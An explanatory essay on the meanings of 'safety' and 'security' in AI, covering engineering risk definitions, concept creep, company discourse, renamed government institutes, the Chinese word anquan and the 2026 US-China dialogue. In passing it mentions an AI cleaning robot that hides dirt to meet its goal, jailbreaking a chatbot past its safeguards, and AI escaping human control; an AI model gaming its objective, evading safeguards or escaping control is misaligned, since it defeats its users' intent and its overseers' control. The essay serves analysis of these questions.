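In a compound, "safe" doesn't specify who is protected or from what, so the listener has to work that out. On a tin of tuna, "dolphin-safe" means that the fishing crew took steps to avoid harming dolphins, whereas "shark-safe" swimming means that sharks won't attack the swimmers. In *Conceptual Blending, Form and Meaning*, Fauconnier and Turner (2003) pointed out that "dolphin-safe diving" could describe divers who look for mines while dolphins protect them. Shoppers understand the label on the tin because they know that some fishing methods kill dolphins. When people interpret such a phrase without any context, they imagine a minimal one, usually the most familiar.

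A "safe chatbot" could therefore be one that is unlikely to hurt its users, one that won't help its users hurt other people, or one that hackers can't tamper with. Engineers call the last of these security. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as preventing hostile people or conditions from harming the system.

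### Freedom from unacceptable risk

Almost nothing is safe in the strict sense, so people who certify aircraft and power stations use a definition that allows for some risk. According to *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025), the dominant definition in industry is that a safe system is free from, or does not cause, unacceptable risk of harm. Harm means damage to human health, property or the environment, and risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) quotes an international standard with nearly the same wording, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

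In safety engineering, harm to health has mostly meant death, bodily injury and severe psychological injury such as trauma. Engineers also look at how a system affects its operators. For example, a pilot may react too slowly if a display is crowded with information.

Engineers begin with hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm. They estimate how likely and how severe each one is, compare the risk with a limit, and add protection if the risk is too high. Engineering standards define four safety integrity levels for protective devices, based on how often they fail. As a hypothetical example, suppose the pressure in a chemical plant rises dangerously about once every 10 years, and a valve is meant to open automatically to release it. If the authorities accept one explosion in 50,000 years, the valve may fail only once in every 5,000 times it is needed, or 0.02% of the time. That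 calls for a level 3 valve, which fails between 0.01% and 0.1% of the time. If they accept one explosion in 5,000 years, the valve may fail once in 500 times, or 0.2%, which calls for level 2 (between 0.1% and 1%). Someone has to decide how many explosions are acceptable before the engineers can calculate how reliable the valve has to be.

That decision is a value judgement. Khlaaf and Myers West trace the point to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the mathematical analysis of risk. Starr compared one person disabled for a year with 365 people each disabled for a day. Someone who adds up the days will count the two as equally bad, but many people would think the first is worse, and no measurement can show who is right. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, because people normally accept risks of that size in daily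 life. He held that in a democracy, technologists should estimate risks and let others decide which to accept.

Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, adds that whether a risk is unacceptable depends on who is judging it and what else is at stake. For example, a surgeon's incision injures the patient on purpose, but the expected benefit can justify it. Habli therefore wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to help decide which risks are acceptable.

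To an engineer, a judgement that something is safe also applies only to a stated use. A driverless car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Engineers call the conditions for which they designed a system its operational design domain. Aviation authorities likewise approve a particular design against particular requirements. A company may justify a claim of safety with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. The British nuclear industry introduced safety cases more than sixty years ago.

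### What AI researchers mean by "safe"

AI researchers use "safe" in several other ways. Some call a system safe if it causes no accidents, meaning unintended harm. Others judge a system by its output. Fearnley and Habli cite proposals for safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests, that would cover offensive language, hate speech and sexual content. Researchers also try to provoke a model into giving harmful answers, which they call red-teaming. A third group calls a system safe if its behaviour matches human intentions or values, which is roughly what researchers call alignment.

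These senses can conflict. If a model helps a fraudster write a convincing letter, the output is harmful, but it isn't an accident, because the fraudster meant to do harm. If a model writes a good speech for a novelist's bigoted character, it has done what she intended but may still fail a test for hate speech. A medical model that politely recommends the wrong dose could pass the same test and injure a patient.

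None of these senses includes the two things engineers insist on, a context of use and a limit on acceptable risk. Researchers can add both, for instance by testing a medical model on one hospital's patients and comparing its errors with a limit the hospital has set. But a reader who sees only the word "safe" can't tell whether they did.

### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli, both at the University of York, argue that the concept of safety has widened as people have applied it to AI. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it in 2016 for the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm. In the 1970s, for example, researchers used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. The term later spread to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or intimidating someone online, which Haslam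 called horizontal creep. It also came to include milder behaviour, such as unintentional or one-off acts, which he called vertical creep.

Fearnley and Habli take the engineering definition as their baseline and find both kinds of creep in discussions of AI. The new kinds of harm include society-wide injustices. A British government discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit listed bias and disruption to labour markets among the harms to consider when assessing whether a system is safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed a definition broad enough to include discriminatory hiring software, damage to democratic institutions and poor working conditions for the people who help build AI. Fearnley and Habli also count existential risks as new to the concept, such as an AI system that escapes human control and causes human extinction.

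The milder harms mostly concern mental wellbeing. Safety engineers have long counted trauma as harm, but some researchers now want safety tests to measure a chatbot's effect on its users' moods and emotions. Fearnley and Habli think changes in technology explain much of this shift. A nuclear power station was a largely closed system that followed fixed procedures, so engineers could list most of the ways it might hurt someone. Chatbots talk to people about almost anything and adapt to each user, so they can do harm in ways older machines could not.

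The examples show that people now use "safety" for all these harms, but they are weaker evidence of how this came about. Concept creep is a change over time, whereas much of the argument compares safety engineers with AI researchers, officials and campaigners, who may never have used the engineers' definition. Many of the quotations would be the same if these groups had always used the word differently. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are describing both changes over time and differences between safety in general and AI safety. The engineers' definition was also already changing. Habli wrote in his 2024 paper that system safety had recently begun to include psychological wellbeing.

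One could also argue that existential risk is not a new *kind* of harm, since human extinction would harm human health on the largest possible scale. Fearnley and Habli reply that the concern goes beyond death to the loss of human autonomy and of humanity's ability to create things of value.

They see two benefits in the wider concept. First, it encourages risk assessors to look beyond a model's data and design to the people and institutions around it, and to notice how different risks interact. Second, because "safe" can now refer to so many harms, developers are under more pressure to specify which ones they have reduced and for whom. Safety cases would be a natural place to do this. The second benefit is still largely a hope, since most existing safety cases concern physical harm.

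Fearnley and Habli describe AI safety as a field whose members disagree about what it covers. After the 2023 summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination at work. Some researchers who study the reliability of AI systems do not want to be associated with effective altruism or longtermism, two movements that have promoted work on existential risk. A vague concept of safety also makes it easier for developers to present general improvements in a model's abilities as improvements in safety, a practice called "safetywashing".

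Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is progress or regress. They argue that the word "safety" stops being useful for deciding what to test or who is responsible if it covers every problem with AI, but that assessments will miss much of the damage AI systems do if it covers only the traditional harms. They ask researchers, companies and officials to state which conception of safety they are using.

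### The charge that AI research confuses safety with alignment

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, takes a firmer view. In her 2023 paper for the security company Trail of Bits, she argues that AI researchers have confused safety with meeting system requirements, which set out what a system must do to satisfy the people who want it. She considers alignment with human goals and values to be one of these requirements. Safety is about the harm a system can do to others, and a system can do harm while meeting all its requirements as well as by failing to meet them. Evidence that a system does what people intended is therefore not enough to show that it is safe.

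Khlaaf illustrates this with a driverless car. One system requirement is that the car moves into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force other road users, travelling at legal speeds, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could move into the correct lane on every journey and still break the safety requirement each time by making a motorcyclist brake hard.

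Khlaaf anticipates the objection that a car that endangered motorcyclists would not really be aligned, since human values include not endangering them. She replies that however good the intentions behind a system are, its designers will not foresee every harm, so they still need a separate process for finding hazards and judging the risks. This is a good argument that alignment is not sufficient for safety, but it is less convincing as support for her further claim that alignment is not even a part of safety. Her own account of safety includes harm that arises when a system fails to do what people intended, and some alignment failures are of this kind.

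Khlaaf extended the charge in her 2025 paper with Sarah Myers West, arguing that AI developers also confuse safety with capability. Both were then at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the AI industry. A developer may, for instance, test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and present the result as a finding about safety. Khlaaf and Myers West object that such tests measure what people might do with a model, not the hazards that arise when an organisation uses it for a particular job. They accept that engineers' methods could make capability tests more useful.

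They also accuse companies of borrowing engineering terms and changing their meaning. They say Google DeepMind's safety framework describes a safety case as a basis for setting a target for how robust a model's safeguards should be. In traditional practice, the target comes from a limit on acceptable risk, and the safety case is the argument that the system meets that target. A military buyer who knows the traditional meaning may assume that the company has followed the traditional procedure and approve a system that nobody has shown to be safe.

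Much of the paper is about who decides how much risk from AI is acceptable. No public body has settled this, so according to Khlaaf and Myers West, developers are deciding for themselves. They point to companies' claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe". The companies don't define a catastrophe or give a figure for how likely one may be. Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss many concerns about autonomous AI as speculative. Readers can reject that view and still accept the complaint about vocabulary, because the meaning of "safety case" doesn't depend on whether a model might act against its developers' wishes.

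### Models with many uses

AI developers' best reply is that a general-purpose model has no single context of use. An engineer who chooses a valve knows which plant it is for. People will use a language model to draft letters, write software and ask about their symptoms, and its developer has to decide whether to release it before most of those uses exist. At that stage the developer can test only the model itself, by checking what it says, whether it follows instructions and what it could help someone do. Some results matter almost everywhere. A model that gives anyone clear instructions for making a weapon is a problem whether it runs in a school or a bank. Assessing one use at a time could miss this, because no organisation plans to use the model to make weapons.

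Khlaaf proposes defining the conditions of use more carefully, through an operational design domain for AI systems that covers the field of application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at risk. She lists 17 sample fields, from finance to journalism, and would require a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Nobody would have to show that a model is safe for every conceivable task, just as approving an aeroplane doesn't require certifying a vehicle that both flies and drives.

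Habli points out an obstacle to this, which is that developers of general-purpose models often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose, while the organisations that use the models for particular tasks often can't examine the model or its training data. A hospital, for example, knows its patients and staff but may lack the information to estimate how often the model will go wrong. The developer has more of that information but knows much less about the hospital.

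The estimates would be difficult even if everyone shared what they knew. Engineers can measure how often a valve fails. But Khlaaf writes that the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns, not what it learns, so engineers can't work out its behaviour from its design. She leaves estimating likelihoods to future work. So by her own account, engineers can't yet fully apply their definition of safety to these models.

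The developers' reply explains why they test models without a context, but it doesn't make the results evidence of safety in the engineering sense. A developer can accurately report that a model refused nearly all the harmful requests in a set of tests. If the developer shortens this to "the model is safe", an engineer may reasonably ask what it is safe for and who accepted the remaining risk.

### How companies write about safety

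De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three companies with widely used chatbots, present safety to the public. They published the study at CHI, a major conference on how people interact with computers. They searched each company's website for pages containing "harm", "responsibility", "trust", "safety", "transparency", "accountability" or "mitigation", and had collected the top 25 results for each company by July 2025. Of these 75 documents, 38 were news updates, 28 were opinion or policy pieces and 9 were help or research pages.

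The researchers used critical discourse analysis, a method of examining how a text's wording makes some people seem entitled to authority and some arrangements seem natural. Two of them developed a list of codes by reading samples separately and comparing results, and one of the two then applied the codes to the whole collection. The researchers recorded the topics in the documents, then how those topics were presented, and finally looked for patterns and omissions.

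De and colleagues found that the companies divided responsibility among themselves, their users, governments and civil society, but were vague about who would be held accountable for actual harm. The companies described their own safety committees in detail and supported some outside regulation, but asked for it to be limited. Anthropic wanted rules to be as "surgical" as possible, and Google warned governments against changing liability law without thorough research.

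The documents also treated safety as a continuing process of testing, releasing, monitoring and correcting. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and that it therefore releases new systems gradually and learns from how people use them. In safety engineering, a safety case typically supports a decision about whether a system may go into operation, whereas OpenAI describes putting the system into operation as one of the ways to make it safe. When a company says it "takes safety seriously", it may be describing its work on a system, but a reader may take this as a claim about how safe the system is.

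Comparisons with older industries were common. Anthropic likened its evaluations to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and test flights of new aircraft. A Google paper explained the problem of badly chosen goals with a cleaning robot that has to remove visible dirt as fast as possible and hides it under the carpet. The robot is an example of the confusion that Khlaaf describes. It has failed to do what its owner wanted, but nobody is hurt, and a safety engineer would probably call it defective rather than unsafe.

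De and colleagues concluded that the companies bring outsiders into the discussion of what safety means but keep the power to set priorities for themselves. In their documents, the companies often present closeness to the technology as the qualification needed to define safety. OpenAI, for example, argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to deal with AI's effects on society, and that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Khlaaf and Myers West similarly complain that developers choose their own limits on risk, but they draw on engineering practice, while De and colleagues draw on company websites.

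The conclusion depends heavily on interpretation. Google wrote that it would be undemocratic to leave companies to set the standards for some uses of AI with very large effects on society. De and colleagues read this as a way of strengthening Google's authority over all the other uses. That may be right, but if even an explicit concession counts as a claim to authority, it is hard to think of anything Google could have written that would count against the conclusion.

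De and colleagues define safety broadly, covering inclusion, equal access, transparency and accountability, and they kept relevant documents that never mentioned "safety". Their finding that the companies discuss safety in terms of responsibility and accountability therefore partly reflects the researchers' own search terms. They warn that the results do not generalise, that public documents may not match what happens inside a company, and that they did not test how readers understand the documents. The study is better evidence of how three companies wanted to appear by mid-2025 than of what their employees mean by "safe".

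### A companion chatbot

Suppose a company offers a chatbot to adults who want someone to talk to. It is never abusive, and it refuses to explain how to make weapons or to encourage self-harm. As its designers intended, it remembers what users tell it, responds warmly and makes them want to come back. A lonely user starts talking to it for several hours every night, stops seeing his friends and feels anxious whenever the service is down. Fearnley and Habli cite studies that link regular use of such chatbots to distress and overdependence in some people.

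Testers who judge the chatbot by its outputs will call it safe, because each message would pass their tests. It is also aligned with its designers' intentions, and it harms the user because it carries them out so well. Someone who counts emotional wellbeing as part of safety would call it unsafe for this user.

A traditional safety engineer might not count the user's anxiety as harm, but would count severe depression. Before judging whether the chatbot is safe, the engineer would also want to know how many users are affected this way and who the company expects to use it. A risk that is acceptable for people practising their French may be unacceptable for people recovering from depression, and the engineer's calculations can't determine what the limit should be for either group.

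## "AI safety" and "AI security" as names, in English and in Chinese

When engineers or companies call a system safe, they are describing that system. In "AI safety", the word is part of a name, either for a field of research or for the job a government gives to a public body. People can agree about which AI systems are safe and still disagree about what the name covers.

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *What Is AI Safety?* why the dispute over names matters. A field's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with, which projects they take seriously and which researchers politicians treat as experts.

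### A broad field and a narrow one

Harding and Kirk-Giannini begin by defining an AI safety research project as one that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Any kind of harm counts, so the definition covers projects on biased hiring software and on AI that could help terrorists. It still excludes a good deal of work that is not mainly about harm, such as research on what gives a company the right to exercise power through its software, which is a question of legitimacy, or on how AI could be used to represent voters better, which aims to do good.

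Many AI safety researchers would probably accept this definition if asked, but they often speak as if the field were much narrower. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote the Wikipedia article on AI safety, which describes the field as preventing "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences" but adds that it is "particularly concerned with existential risks". A 2024 study of the field's culture by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described its members as interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". In this narrow sense, AI safety is mainly or only about catastrophes that future systems might cause.

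Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the mismatch with a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. The manifest concept is the one people believe they are following when they apply a word, and the operative concept is the one that actually guides them. For example, the members of a chess club might say that it is for anyone who enjoys chess, but only ever invite people who play in tournaments. Their manifest concept of a suitable member is someone who enjoys chess, and their operative concept is a tournament player. Similarly, AI safety researchers may say that their field is about harm from AI, but treat work on privacy or bias as marginal. A newcomer who relied on the stated definition could be surprised by what a safety workshop rejects.

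The evidence for this is mostly quotations from papers, websites and mission statements. It shows that prominent people and organisations use the narrow concept. It can't show how common it is, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini did not count which papers reviewers accepted or which projects funders supported.

### Which concept would be better

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety people ought to have, a kind of inquiry philosophers call conceptual engineering. They judge each candidate by whether it explains what the field's central research has in common and whether using it would help reduce harm.

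They argue that the broad concept explains more. Most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models, and the methods don't depend on how large the harm is. Researchers who study the calculations inside a model can look for deception or discrimination. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. Harding and Kirk-Giannini similarly object to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. That would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power, as well as proposals to license the largest models, because neither uses an engineer's methods.

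To compare the effects on harm, they imagine several research communities. In one, people rank projects only by how much harm from AI each is likely to prevent, and governments choose advisers in the same way. In another, people consider only catastrophes from future systems, so they rank other projects low however much good those would do. The second community also favours insiders. Two teams might run similar experiments on a present-day model, but only the one that claimed its results would carry over to more powerful systems would count as doing safety research. A company could also advertise its concern about distant catastrophes while resisting rules for the products it sells now.

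Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophes by arguing that it would only stop giving them automatic priority. Work on catastrophes will still come first if it prevents more harm than other work, although they suspect that it doesn't.

The first community reduces harm most in this comparison because Harding and Kirk-Giannini define it as the one that ranks projects by how much harm they prevent. They haven't shown that real funders would do this if everyone adopted the broad concept. They also say that technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that already exist. If that is right, funders who like results they can check may pass over work on a catastrophe that has never happened, even when that work would prevent more harm. A separate field with its own budget is one way to protect such work.

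Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the risks of AI for more than a decade, gave the journalist Albergotti a simpler argument for separation in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024). He said that keeping AI from killing everyone and making sure banks' AI systems lend fairly are different problems that people should think about differently, so they should have different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long worked on existential risks, said that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. Albergotti added that no single agency or profession could deal with every effect of AI. He also feared that people trying to prevent AI-assisted bioweapons would lose support if the public associated them with arguments over ethnic diversity in AI-generated pictures.

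These are good reasons for dividing the work, but they don't show which group should keep the word "safety". *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) objects that reserving the word for extinction implies that biased police software is not a safety matter for the people it affects. The narrow group could avoid this objection by choosing another name, such as "extinction prevention". That wouldn't satisfy Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who oppose a separate discipline for existential risks whatever people call it.

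So part of the dispute would remain whatever words people used. According to Bristow and colleagues, people who worry most about extinction generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build AI that nobody can control, while people who concentrate on present harms generally consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues warn that many researchers fit neither description. But someone who puts the chance of uncontrollable AI at 20% has a much stronger reason to want a field devoted to it than someone who puts it at one in a million.

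The two sides also disagree about who used the name first. Albergotti wrote that for most of the previous decade, "AI safety" belonged to a small group of people who worried about catastrophes. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on AI rights, told him that academics and technology companies' trust-and-safety teams had used a broad definition from the beginning, and that the British government had tried to narrow it. Both accounts could be true of different people, since Albergotti also reported that researchers studying bias and surveillance used to see themselves as working in separate fields.

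### Two American policy texts

The two conceptions also appear in American policy. Nelson led the preparation of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles without legal force that the White House published in 2022. In 2024, California's legislature passed the bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Together, the two texts show how far apart official uses of "safe" could be.

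Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compared the Blueprint with SB 1047 shortly before the veto. The Blueprint's first principle is "Safe and Effective Systems". As Wang reads it, a system is safe if its risks stay within an acceptable limit under normal use. Those risks include harms such as discrimination, which independent auditors should check for. SB 1047 was mainly meant to stop certain AI models from causing mass casualties or very large financial losses, including when malicious people use them in ways that most users never would.

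Wang concluded that a model could be safe under either text and fail the other. For example, a hospital might use a program to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the program might miss many cases, especially among women. It could not plausibly cause a mass-casualty event, so there would be no reason to object to it under SB 1047. But it would fail the Blueprint's principle, because it harms patients while doing the job the hospital bought it for.

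The second system is a general-purpose model that a company offers as a writing assistant. Independent auditors find that it works well and treats different groups of users alike, but a skilled attacker could use it to shut down a region's electricity supply. It could satisfy the Blueprint on Wang's reading, yet it is the kind of model that SB 1047 was written for. Under the Blueprint, however, developers should also reduce unsafe outcomes beyond a system's intended use, so a strict auditor might reject the writing assistant too. The sepsis program therefore shows the difference between the Blueprint and SB 1047 more clearly.

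Politicians have also tried to change what the narrow camp's terms mean. During Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" She presumably knew that the organisers used "existential" for threats to humanity as a whole. Wang thinks she was asking whose safety the summit was about.

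### Safety against security

Engineers have long distinguished safety from security, and Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, want AI researchers to do the same. They explain the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Safety means protecting the message from accidents, such as noise on the line that garbles it. Alice can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and if Bob repeats the calculation and gets a different number, he knows that something has gone wrong. Security means protecting the message from an opponent, in this case an eavesdropper called Eve, who can change it and calculate a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key shared only with Bob.

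Lin and colleagues define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A self-driving car may be safe in ordinary traffic but easy for a hacker to take over, and a medical system may keep its data secure but give worse advice to some groups of patients. One kind of failure can also lead to the other, as when a hacker makes the car crash.

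The distinction works less well when someone uses an AI system to hurt other people. If a terrorist tricks a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards, Lin and colleagues would call this a security failure, because he attacked the chatbot. If the chatbot has no safeguards and answers his questions, the case fits neither definition well, because he intends the harm but has not attacked the chatbot's data, algorithms or operations. Specialists have not agreed on a name for such cases. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, written by a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, included malicious use under "safety", but weeks later the British government was calling it "security".

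Computer-security specialists use "AI security" to mean protecting models from outside threats, such as hacking, data theft and tampering with training material. The experts interviewed for Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* agreed on this meaning. Ministers, however, often use the term to mean protecting the country from people who use AI.

### The renamed institutes

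Britain's Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, announcing the change at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

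In the same announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's stated goal at its launch in November 2023, which according to eWeek was to "explore all the risks", including social harms. Kyle and Hogarth may have been describing what the staff were doing, while eWeek was describing what the government had said they would do. The government removed bias from the institute's stated job, but its announcement did not name any project that would end.

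Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that other parts of his department were already dealing with bias, for example through a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. He also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves", not only from people who misuse them. Lin and colleagues would use "safety" for cases where an AI system acts harmfully without anyone directing it. So the institute kept the central concern of the narrow conception of AI safety, even though its name no longer includes "safety".

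Outside observers disagreed about how much had changed. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne told Axios that some safety work seemed to be continuing, such as efforts to stop AI from generating images of child abuse. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, feared that people would come to see AI safety as censorship. He also doubted that new names would affect regulation much, because he thought earlier efforts had been largely ineffective.

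Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who accuses AI researchers of confusing safety with alignment, was more worried about the institute's partnership with a defence laboratory. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, took it as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI. She feared that officials would examine these systems superficially "under the banner of security" and approve them too early. She considered the systems themselves a threat to national security, because enemies could exploit their weaknesses or extract secret data used to train them.

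The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. It describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". That description would fit an institute with either "safety" or "security" in its name.

The American government also dropped "safety", but did not replace it with "security". On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security". He promised that CAISI would not limit innovators this way, but would ensure that AI systems met national security standards. Carvao (2025), writing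 for Harvard's Kennedy School, found this language somewhat contradictory and thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation.

Much of the testing remained. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" could exclude a lot, since it is hard to demonstrate in advance that people will lose control of a future system. The department also asked CAISI to compare American AI with that of rival countries, look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems and oppose foreign regulation it considered unnecessary. The department's list does not mention privacy or workforce skills, which Albergotti had reported as part of the old institute's mandate.

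Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw more continuity than Carvao did. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie described the change as continuing the institute's "core mission under a new name". The two readings are compatible, because MacKenzie was looking at what the staff would do and Carvao at the reasons Lutnick gave for the change.

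Albergotti warned in 2024 that a broad definition would drag AI safety into political fights. The following year, both governments distanced their institutes from topics such as bias and censorship, which fits his warning but doesn't prove that the broad definition was the cause. They kept the institutes' work on weapons and cyberattacks, but dropped the word "safety" from the names even with this narrower focus.

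### One Chinese word

Chinese uses one common word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", as in *shipin anquan* (food safety) and *guojia anquan* (national security). Chinese speakers can add other words to make the difference clear, but *rengong zhineng anquan* ("AI *anquan*") could mean AI safety, AI security or both. When the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a Chinese translation that used *anquan* for the old name would still have fit the new one.

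Anyone who translates *anquan* into English has to choose between "safety" and "security". In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee published a document on managing AI risks with *anquan* in its title, and the official English title is *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The committee's own name also contains *anquan*, but its official English name uses "cybersecurity".

The translators chose the title "AI Safety Governance Framework", but "AI Security Governance Framework" would also have been a fair translation. Either title could lead an English reader to overlook part of the document. "Safety" may suggest accidents, bias or systems that escape human control, while "security" might suggest hackers, spies and threats to the state. The document covers all of these subjects, including model theft, tampering with training data, discrimination and the possibility that people will lose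 control of AI.

Chinese uses one word, 安全 (anquan), for both "safety" and "security". The title of a Chinese framework therefore can't show that China and Britain are heading in opposite directions, though someone might conclude this after reading that Britain has moved from "safety" to "security" while China publishes a "safety" framework.

### Talks with two names

In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments gave different names to the same set of talks. Officials from both countries held the talks before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described their subject as "AI related issues". The next day, 22 September, President Donald Trump suggested to the United Nations that AI might be called "super intelligence", or SI. According to Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), his reason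 was that "artificial" can make people think of something that isn't real.

After Trump and Xi met, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Its purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", according to the text quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two governments would also set up a channel to tell each other about incidents. The White House also said the two presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

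Beijing's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Asked about the name, a Chinese spokesperson said China attached importance to the U.S. position and respected the wording the United States had adopted, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. The spokesperson added that all parties could continue to discuss the technology and seek consensus. A government can respect another's wording without adopting it, so this reply falls short of the agreement the White House described. Some English-language coverage still reported an agreement. For example, the summary of Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, states as fact that both presidents agreed to the new term.

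The two governments are unlikely to confuse each other, because each knows what the other calls the talks, but other readers may be confused. AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, so a researcher could reasonably take a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to be about such systems. American officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the American state broadcaster VOA, describes Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, as an "SI platform".

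Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that Trump told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders the same day that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI". Trump uses "SI", or "super intelligence", to mean AI, so he was opposing restrictions on AI, though he also told the summit that its "bad elements" needed careful management. Someone who knows only the researchers' meaning of the term, machines more intelligent than people, would think he was refusing any control over such machines.

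The two governments used their own vocabulary to describe the Shenzhen meeting. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". It also quotes China's state news agency, Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep AI under human control. Xi's remark, unlike Bessent's, was not limited to military decisions.

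"Security risks" is probably a translation of *anquan* again. An English reader might think of cyberattacks or spying, but Xi's next point was about human control, which English-speaking researchers usually call a "safety" issue. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes the same remarks with "safety" in its headline and "security risks" in the line below.

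Besides a name for the incident channel, the two governments will have to agree on which incidents it covers. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that they would need to decide how serious an incident must be before one side notifies the other. He thought a likely case was an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. An American official who thinks the channel is for "safety" might expect it to cover only the accidents, whereas a Chinese official who thinks it is for *anquan* could expect it to cover both.

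## "Dangerous capability" in research papers and company frameworks

Government AI institutes and AI developers both spend much of their testing looking for "dangerous capabilities" in models.

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper to use the phrase, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes warned that further progress could give models capabilities that pose extreme risks, such as skill at cyberattacks or at manipulating people. They asked for dangerous capability evaluations, which test what harm a model is able to do, and alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to do it. An honest locksmith has a dangerous capability in this sense, because he could break into a house even if he never would.

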